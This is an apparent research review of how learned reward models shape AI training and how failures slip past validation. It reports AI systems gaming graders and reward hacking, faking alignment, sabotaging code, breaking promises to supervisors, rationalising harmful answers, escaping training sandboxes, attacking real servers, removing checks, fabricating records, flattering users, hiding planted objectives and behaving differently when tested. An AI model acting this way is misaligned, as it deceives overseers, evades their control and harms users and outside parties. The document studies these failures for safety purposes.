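Each of these guarantees depends on something a developer cannot easily measure. Accuracy tests could still be useful if they predicted how training usually turns out, but their results depend on which answers they use.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by a stronger reward model, which stood in for the true reward. They varied how many of the comparisons used answers from the policy they were about to train, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. The rest came from a public dataset of answers by other models.

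| Share of comparisons using the policy's own answers | Accuracy on dataset answers | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.438 |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% | 0.616 |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |

The reward model in the first row is the most accurate of the five on the dataset, but it is only slightly better than chance on the answers it will have to score. Distribution shift probably explains only part of this 17.5-point gap. One policy's answers to a prompt tend to be similar, which makes them harder to rank, and even the model trained only on such answers reached just 66%. The 7-point difference between the first and last rows is a better estimate of how much accuracy the first model loses because the answers are unfamiliar.

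The policy had not yet trained on any of these rewards, so the table does not include the further shift that training causes. McKinney and colleagues mention a finding by Bai and colleagues, whose reward model predicted human choices less well when it scored both answers highly. This suggests that accuracy gets worse as training pushes the policy towards higher-scoring answers.

Mixing the two kinds of comparison seems worthwhile. In the third row, half of the comparisons use the policy's own answers, which raises accuracy on those answers by about 5 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the dataset.

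### What benchmark scores predict

Public benchmarks test reward models on a fixed set of answers. RewardBench, an early one, became a poor guide as reward models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that, among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies after training.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished requests from real users. The reward model usually has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original.

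They then measured how well the scores predict results in use. For best-of-n sampling, they used each of 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers per question, with questions on mathematics, coding, general knowledge and following instructions. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy against 17 reward models. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but among those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark, a higher score made little difference. The policies trained against these models did about as well as one trained by DPO on the same kind of preference data. The DPO policy averaged 60.3 on the evaluation tasks, compared with 54.1 before preference training.

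Some reward models with top scores hardly improved the policy. This happened most when the reward model was trained from a different base model or on different prompts than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

The experiment provides little evidence about safety. For each training run, the team reported the best saved version of the policy, which hides any later decline from overoptimisation. They also measured only average ability on standard tasks, which can hide rare failures.

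### Why a more accurate reward model can teach less

Accuracy measures only whether the reward model ranks answers correctly. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, because the policy learns from differences between the scores of its own answers. If these scores are nearly the same, the policy has almost nothing to learn from, even if the ranking is perfect. Razin and colleagues measure this spread with *reward variance*, the variance of the scores across the policy's answers to a prompt.

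They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. In a simplified setting, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast. The inaccurate model only has to give a very high score to one good answer. Variance also depends on the policy's answers, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another, and no single ranking of reward models can reflect this.

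To test this, they compressed the stronger reward model's scores without changing their order. This version had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.111, and it improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one imperfect proxy even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Across the five trained reward models and the compressed one, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset. Including the compressed model partly accounts for the negative correlation, and six reward models are very few for estimating a correlation.

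These results are about speed, and faster learning can also mean faster reward hacking. With enough training, the policies trained on proxies stopped improving sooner than the one trained on the true reward, and some got worse. Reward models that were accurate on the dataset but not on the policy's own answers tended to cause this. In another experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward with less drift from the initial policy. So accuracy, particularly on the policy's own answers, still matters for safety, even though it is a poor guide to how quickly a policy will improve.

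### Retraining as a test

Optimisation finds errors that a random sample misses, so optimising a reward model is a stricter test of it. A developer can freeze the model, train several new policies on it from scratch, and check what they do. McKinney and colleagues found that this can reveal failures that were not apparent from the original policy, even when the labels contain no human biases.

McKinney and colleagues urge researchers to report such tests routinely. But a reward that passes can still fail if training goes on for longer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses human preferences to correct proxy rewards. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were close to optimal in simulations of traffic, insulin dosing and a pandemic, but the insulin policy deteriorated when it was given substantially more training than the correction process had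 used. The paper recommends training new policies for about as long as the correction process.

A successful retraining test therefore supports using a reward model with a policy, training method and amount of training similar to those in the test, but not optimising it without limit. The test also works only if someone can recognise a bad policy. In these simulations, the researchers could look up the true reward, but a developer who retrains a language model has to judge the new policies by testing their behaviour, which is no easier than judging the policy they originally wanted to release.

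## Whether training is a controlled setting

Skalse and colleagues would let developers optimise a learned reward in a safe and controlled setting. This is good advice only if a policy that exploits the reward does little damage before anyone validates it. At a minimum, the policy's actions must not affect the outside world, developers must be able to correct errors in the reward as the policy finds them, and the policy must not keep behaving badly once the reward is gone. The last condition is easy to overlook, but a developer who discards the reward and keeps the policy also keeps whatever behaviour the policy learned from the reward.

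Training in a simulation has little effect on the outside world. Leike and colleagues point out that a simulation has no unacceptable outcomes, because in the worst case someone stops the program and restarts it. But a personal assistant that sends real emails, or a cooking robot that might use a poisonous ingredient, can have unacceptable outcomes.

### Correcting the reward while the policy trains

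The best evidence that people can correct a reward in time comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents on nine Atari games. Each agent first imitated recorded human play, then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. The reward model kept learning as the agent trained. In the fullest version, it received 500 comparisons at the start and another 6,300 during training. In most experiments, a program made the comparisons from the game's true score, which the agent could not see.

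To test how much the continuing feedback mattered, the researchers froze the reward model from the most successful run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent should have had an easier task, since the reward model had finished learning, but it did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still being updated. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, because it found behaviour that sharply raised the predicted reward and lowered the true score.

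Hero is the most worrying of the three because its learned reward had closely followed the true score when Ibarz and colleagues compared the two on a successful agent's play. A new agent starting from scratch plays differently, so this agreement did not prevent it from exploiting the reward.

When feedback continued, exploitation did not last. Once a new trick became common in the agent's play, it appeared in the clips being compared, and the reward model learned to score it lower. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models, and concluded that online feedback is effective against it in Atari games. In some runs, exploitation still occurred temporarily, and true performance fell as the predicted reward rose, especially when they added errors to the labels.

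Leike and colleagues recommend continued feedback for reward models in general. They add that the agent should ideally help decide when it needs feedback, because timely feedback could otherwise be prohibitively expensive.

People notice common exploits sooner than rare ones. Ibarz and colleagues chose clips at random. If an exploit appears in 1% of clips, a batch of 100 comparisons, which contains 200 clips, has an 87% chance of including it. If it appears in 0.1% of clips, the chance is 18%. This delay hardly matters for a trick that wastes time in Hero, since the agent has to use it often to gain much from it, but it matters a great deal for an action that does serious harm the first time.

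The remedy also depends on the quality of the feedback. When human contractors gave the feedback instead of the program, agents did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors seem to have tried to steer the agent by preferring clips in which it explored in promising directions. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated fruitless behaviour. Continued feedback can therefore add errors to a reward model as well as remove them, and people cannot correct errors they don't see, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp.

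### Learning about danger before acting

Feedback on what an agent has already done comes too late if the action was unacceptable. Large penalties may not prevent such actions. Suppose an agent loses 100 points for breaking a vase, but breaking it opens up a loophole that earns one point per step. After 200 steps, the agent is 100 points ahead. Leike and colleagues therefore suggest blocking some actions outright, and training reward models that are accurate about situations the agent has never encountered.

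Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, turned the second suggestion into a method called ReQueST. It lets people judge dangerous behaviour without any agent having to carry it out, in three steps:

1. Train a model of the environment on recorded behaviour, so that it can predict what follows from each action. Nobody labels anything at this stage.
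2. Use that model to invent sequences of behaviour, ask a person to label each moment as good, unsafe or neutral, and fit a reward model to the labels. Repeat until the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.
3. Only then release an agent, which plans its actions using both models.

The second step depends on inventing useful sequences. For each sequence τ, ReQueST looks for the highest value of

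J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

Here p(τ) is how likely the sequence is under the model of the environment, and λ sets how realistic the sequence has to be. J measures how informative the label would be, and ReQueST uses four versions of it in turn. The first favours sequences on which several copies of the reward model disagree. The second favours sequences with the highest predicted reward, to find reward hacking so that a person can mark it as bad. The third favours sequences with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of unsafe behaviour, and the fourth favours sequences unlike any already labelled.

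Reddy and colleagues tested this with simulated users. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap near the opposite corner. It started next to the goal during training but next to the trap in the test. ReQueST learned to recognise 100% of the unsafe positions, and its agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods collected labels only on behaviour in the training environment and never learned about the trap, and their agents fell into it 75% of the time.

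The researchers designed this test so that methods relying on real behaviour would fail, and a position in the trap was easy to invent because a position is just two numbers. In more realistic tasks, the method depends more on the model of the environment. In a car-racing game with images, ReQueST did best when it could invent only sequences that were possible according to this model. Training the model can also be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues trained it on random behaviour, which may include unsafe acts, although they note that developers could use safe demonstrations instead and reuse the model for many later tasks.

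### A test with real people in three dimensions

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tried ReQueST with human data in a more complicated world. The agent saw an arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, and falling off the edge counted as unsafe.

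Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena while trying to stay safe, and those 160 hours produced about 10 million frames for the model of the environment. The reward model took only 10 more hours, in which one contractor watched 700 short clips of invented behaviour and drew a curve for each showing how good each moment was. Of these clips, 500 followed random actions, and the other 200 came from a search for the highest and lowest rewards that the first reward model predicted.

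An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward ate all three apples, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts, depending on the size of the arena. All of these were accidents by the contractors as they explored. When Rahtz and colleagues removed the recordings that contained accidents and repeated the whole process, the agent was about as safe as before, so it did not need examples of accidents to learn to avoid the edge.

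In another version, the agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks in the arena. This imitates a reward process that an agent can physically interfere with. The ordinary agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward permanently high, and barely attempted the task. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, though it touched the blocks more often than it fell off the edge in the other version. Its reward came from models that people had trained in advance, so moving the blocks gained it nothing. Leike and colleagues had likewise argued that an agent that plans has no incentive to change its reward if it judges future outcomes by its current reward model.

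These results show that an agent can learn what is dangerous with almost no dangerous behaviour, but the project took 170 hours of human work for a task that a child could do at once. By comparison, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to backflip with less than an hour of feedback. Most of the 170 hours went into the model of the environment, which developers could reuse. The learned reward was also incomplete. It measured how close the agent was to an apple, so the best policy would have been to walk up to an apple and stand there. The team had to add a hand-written bonus for eating it.

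Rahtz and colleagues say the method requires somebody who can explore safely, which is difficult for a task like helicopter aerobatics. It also helps if people can see danger coming, as they can with a cliff. By contrast, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly. Most importantly, people must be able to recognise unsafe behaviour. Rahtz and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for current tasks but possibly too strong for future systems, which might interfere with their rewards in ways that nobody can recognise.

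### When cheating in training changes the policy

Even if training happens entirely inside a computer and breaks nothing, the policy can learn habits that outlast the reward. For example, OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins after the company removed the reward that encouraged this. Mentioning goblins is harmless, but other habits might not be.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for real models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to cheating on tests. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well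 in conversations, but it still behaved badly when working as an agent.

The experiment shows what can happen once a model has learned to cheat, but not how often models learn this unaided, because the researchers supplied the cheating methods. They also found ways to reduce the damage. For example, when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but did not become malicious elsewhere. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour came from the model learning to do something it treated as wrong, not from the cheating alone.

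Later papers express more doubt about such remedies. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of instruction as a partial solution that can still generalise badly. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can make the misbehaviour appear only in particular contexts instead of removing it. If so, a developer could believe that a policy had stopped misbehaving when it had stopped only in familiar situations.

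### Learning to please the grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied a less obvious habit that they call *reward-seeking*. A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards, where a grader is any process that scores its outputs. This differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeking model behaves as intended as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. It also differs from having learned behaviour that earns reward, which requires no beliefs about a grader.

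Since behaviour alone cannot reveal this habit when the grader and the developers agree, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were the other way round. The measure is

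rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate of the style when leadership prefers it

A large positive difference means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. The two sets of preferences need to be opposites because, if the documents had described only the grader's taste, a model might have followed it on the assumption that users shared it.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether it conflicted with the leadership, users or EU law. The increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. When the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little between versions, which makes it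 less likely that the later versions had merely become better at absorbing documents.

A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but its task then turned out to be impossible without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
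|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, the documents described leadership as having the opposite preference. Before it saw any documents, the late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time. So it could behave honestly, but whether it did depended largely on what it believed would be rewarded. A test in which the model could falsify a report gave a similar result.

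Training that rewarded cheating made models favour the grader more. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one feature of coding style, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points, so the effect varies a lot between models.

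These findings come from unfinished versions of o3, all from a single run, and a released model also goes through safety training. The researchers say they cannot rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured the grader. But when the team tested the method on models it had trained to please a known authority, the method mostly identified the right authority. Its main failure was on a model trained to please users, which had also learned its role least well.

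If the habit is real, it weakens the case for correcting errors during training. When people penalise a bad action, a model whose goals match theirs learns not to do it, but a reward-seeking model may learn only that this grader penalises it. Both models then behave well under supervision, and more feedback may not show which is which, because the reward-seeking model earns full reward whenever it predicts the grader's judgement correctly. In Atari games, Ibarz and colleagues could count an exploit as fixed once it disappeared from play, but its disappearance would be much weaker evidence of a fix in a model that reasons about who is scoring it.

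### How much of this applies to preference reward models

Most of this evidence concerns task graders, such as unit tests, rather than reward models trained on human preferences. A program that fakes a test result plainly breaks the rules, and the model that wrote it can often tell. A model that writes longer answers because they score higher may have no reason to treat this as cheating. If wider misbehaviour comes from learning to do things the model treats as wrong, padding should cause much less of it than faking tests does. Sycophancy is harder to place, because a model that agrees with a mistake it could have corrected is knowingly doing something close to lying. These experiments did not test whether sycophancy leads to wider misbehaviour.

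The basic process probably does carry over. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, and predicting what will score well is useful whether the score comes from a unit test or a reward model. Højmark and colleagues include reward models in their definition of a grader, and suggest that a chatbot may be most aware of what earns reward in conversation, where it trained on preferences. They also cite a 2025 experiment that concerns preference rewards more directly, in which Marks and colleagues gave a language model beliefs about what reward models prefer, and the model then behaved accordingly.

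Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, provide evidence from a reward closer to human preference. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, to follow a written set of rules that included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded it for breaking those rules. In one experiment, the reward came from another language model, which scored how compliant and comprehensive each answer was. The scoring model applied this standard to harmful requests only if they had been rewritten as mathematics problems.

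Without the training on rules, the model's rate of seriously harmful answers to new requests of this kind rose from 8% to 82% within 60 training steps. With it, the rate was 60% after 60 steps and about as high as the other model's after 120. Rewarding the model for following its rules on some of the other prompts slowed the rise further, but the rate still reached 65%. In 92% of the rule-trained model's harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that its rules did not apply, for example because the weapon was only a small one, compared with 34% for the model without training on rules.

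After a second experiment, which rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the models trained on rules still cheated less than the original model on text tasks unlike those in training. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded harmful answers on purpose, which pushes a policy toward harm much more strongly than the accidental errors of an ordinary reward model would. Even so, the experiment is evidence against relying on good early training to protect a policy from a faulty reward later, because the protection was only temporary and the policy learned to justify what it was doing.

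### Effects outside the training run

Training a chatbot to answer questions has almost no outside effects. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and nobody acts on it. The recommendation from Skalse and colleagues fits this case best. It fits less well when the policy is an agent that runs code or uses other software during training, because how controlled the setting is then depends on the barriers around it.

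Those barriers can fail. In 2026 OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had reached the internet despite restrictions meant to prevent it. The incident bears on the recommendation whatever reward the agent was training on, because the recommendation assumes that an unvalidated policy cannot affect anyone outside. Khursheed and colleagues mention two other incidents from the same year, both during evaluations. OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they had noted in their reasoning that this was out of bounds. A Claude model kept attacking real targets, arguing that they were simulated. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards which conflict with a model's rules could be one factor, but they do not show that this was the cause.

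OpenAI later argued that developers should prepare *safety cases* before frontier training runs, instead of waiting until they have a finished model to release. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a particular setting. They are common in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Leike and colleagues had proposed something similar for trained agents in 2018. Their "safety certificates" were evidence that could convince a third party, such as a score on a secret set of tests or a formal proof.

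The proposal changes the order of the steps in the original recommendation. Skalse and colleagues put validation between training and deployment, which makes sense if training itself is harmless. A safety case for training requires evidence that training is harmless. For a policy trained on a learned reward, the developer would presumably have to show what the policy could reach if it tried to leave its environment, how soon staff would notice it exploiting the reward, and whether they could stop the run in time.

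This is hard because the model does not exist yet. Evidence would have to come from earlier models, smaller runs and attempts to break the barriers, and it could become out of date if new abilities appear partway through a run. Developers could handle that by setting limits in advance and pausing when the model reaches them. Containment is probably the easiest part to argue, since engineers can test a barrier before the run begins. It is much less clear what evidence could show in advance that a policy will not develop a habit of pleasing its grader. The only published way of measuring that habit in o3 involved retraining each saved version 36 times.

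## Whether testing before release catches what the reward taught

Skalse and colleagues recommend that developers validate a policy after training and before deployment. Validation helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the reward that trained the policy. Suppose that before training, 20% of the policy's wrong answers are convincing, meaning the reward model scores them as right. A reviewer who accepts the convincing ones and rejects the rest catches 80% of the mistakes. If training multiplies the odds that a wrong answer is convincing by 16, convincing answers make up 80% of the mistakes, and the same reviewer catches only 20%. A reviewer who instead misses a random 20% of wrong answers still catches 80%.

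A reviewer's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well they will judge the trained policy. The problem also affects automated graders. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's safety report on the model, objects that the evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

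The best-documented case of pre-release testing failing in a commercial product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using people's feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One was a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

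The update had gone through OpenAI's usual checks. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of tasks, generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model, and they seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

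The A/B test was weak evidence because it measured much the same approval as the new reward. It compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the model had just been trained to improve, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These mostly record whether people like an answer at the time. If users tend to approve of answers that agree with them, both a more sycophantic model and a better one will do well on such a test. The test could only have caught faults that annoy people. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

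The expert testers' judgements were more independent because the testers compared the model's behaviour with OpenAI's published rules as well as with their own taste. OpenAI does not report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, so even in hindsight it is hard to know how much weight the company should have given their unease about this one.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended, but the update had already reached a product with 500 million weekly users. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

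OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It planned a trial phase for volunteers, and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. These changes address this failure well, since a sycophancy test does not depend on whether users enjoyed the answer. But each new test covers a fault that somebody has already thought of, and a test for sycophancy would not have caught the habit of mentioning goblins that OpenAI noticed in its models later that year.

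### When people judge the trained model

In the GPT-4o case, users may have approved of answers without checking them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied people who were trying to find mistakes. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote Python programs to solve difficult problems.

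They trained the question-answering model in two runs, one against a general reward model trained on public votes in Chatbot Arena, and the other against a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about such questions. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest unit tests. A pilot study had found that people check programs in a similar way.

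The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from before or after reward training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
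|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The last column covers only cases where the model was wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a change in which questions it got wrong. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after training. They used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs than before, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often.

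There is a serious dispute about how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, examined the code and found that during training the question-answering policy received only the first 482 tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000. The reward models received none of the passage. The policy usually could not work out the answer, and the reward models could not determine whether it was right, so training could reward little except a persuasive argument. In their reruns, the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

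Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer policy that could read long passages, and the full text for both. Accuracy now rose with the reward. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower and still did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text was therefore not the only cause of the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluation and tested only one of the three settings. In programming, about 30% of the problem descriptions had been cut short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that effect.

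Wen and colleagues replied that truncation is common in practice, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. The critics seem right that the question-answering numbers should not be taken as typical. But Wen and colleagues describe a real situation, in which neither the reward model nor the reviewer can check the facts. A developer who trains a policy to summarise long legal files and then asks busy reviewers whether the summaries look right may have much the same problem.

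### Audits for hidden faults

Even an unbiased reviewer who looks at random answers will miss rare faults. If a model makes no serious mistakes on 10,000 representative prompts, its developer can be 95% confident only that it makes fewer than about three per 10,000. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had sent one prompt, a model at that limit would have made about 150,000 serious mistakes a week.

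In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Teams that did not know the objective then audited the model for faults, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. This is encouraging, because a learned reward might teach the same kind of fault. But four teams is a very small sample, and a team cannot repeat the test once it knows the objective.

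Later work replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit as often as researchers like. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an agent solved the same game in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

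Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether such results depend on the model being investigated. They built 56 test models from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, gave each one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. Some learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. An investigating agent based on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

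With only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool used a second language model to write many varied openings for the test model to continue, which raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped somewhat on the easiest models but made results slightly worse on the hardest. How a model was trained mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. Average success across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

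Two of the 14 behaviours resemble what happened to GPT-4o. The agent reliably found constant flattery by chatting, because the flattery appeared in ordinary answers. It had much more trouble with deference to users who were wrong, which it identified in 17 of 64 attempts, or 41 of 64 when it could also read conversations produced by Petri, an automated auditing program. But those conversations distracted it from other faults, and its overall success rate fell to 30.9%.

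Real audits may be easier than this test because developers can use a stronger investigator and spend much more on it. They may be harder because the test allowed ten guesses, whereas a developer has to know which one to act on. The test models' faults were also planted deliberately, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such faults may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually. Wen and colleagues found some evidence for this when they tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity to recognise flawed code. It had been almost perfect on a model with a planted fault, but it did no better than chance on their own models, which nobody had deliberately trained to mislead.

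Audits find faults that nobody planted. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI's auditing agents caught models using other people's credentials to finish tasks, removing checks that blocked them, and fabricating records without telling the user. The share of faults that these audits missed is unknown.

### Inspecting the reward model itself

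Developers could also look for errors in the reward model before any policy trains on it. People who inspect its workings do not have to judge persuasive answers, so they should make different mistakes from people who test the policy. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, by Michaud, Gleave and Russell, adds that a goal may be simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. For example, a passenger in an unfamiliar city can be sure that a friend is driving to the airport without being able to predict the turns.

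Researchers used saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of an input affects a model's output, to guess what a reward model was doing, then tested the guess with made-up inputs. In one grid world, an agent earned 1 point for reaching a green block and covering it. The map suggested that the learned reward depended only on the picture after each move, so the researchers guessed that it was 0 if a green block was visible and 1 if not. When they deleted the block from the picture, the learned reward was close to 1, although the agent had not reached it. In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward depended mostly on the score display instead of the play. Accuracy tests on ordinary data would not have revealed the grid-world error, because the learned and true rewards matched closely on that data.

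The main limitation is that these methods cannot show which oddities matter. Multiplying every score by ten greatly changes the output but leaves the best policy the same, while swapping the scores of the best and second-best outcomes is a small change that can ruin the policy. When the researchers removed the score display from Seaquest, the learned reward became much noisier, but a policy trained on it still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. They warn that the methods are not guaranteed to reveal problems and could give developers a false sense of security. They also fitted their reward models directly to true rewards, which should be easier to learn from than human comparisons.

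Reward models for language are far larger. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model built on features that people can understand, such as one for ethical considerations like privacy and respect. There are too many features to interpret by hand, so GPT-4o describes them, and its descriptions may be wrong.

It is also hard to work out which parts of the network matter. *reward-lens* (2026) presents software tools for inspecting reward models and includes a test on two production models. The parts that seemed to contribute most to a score when researchers added up contributions were not reliably the parts that changed the score when altered. For now, inspection seems useful for finding some errors early, but it is not a good reason to skip testing the policy.

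### When a model recognises a test

Even after training has stopped, a policy can behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. It can make any test of behaviour misleading, however independent the grader is, because the policy may behave differently with users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls it "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

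Developers now report on evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's testing. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Its card for Claude Mythos 5 describes the rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading as "significant, and not always verbalized".

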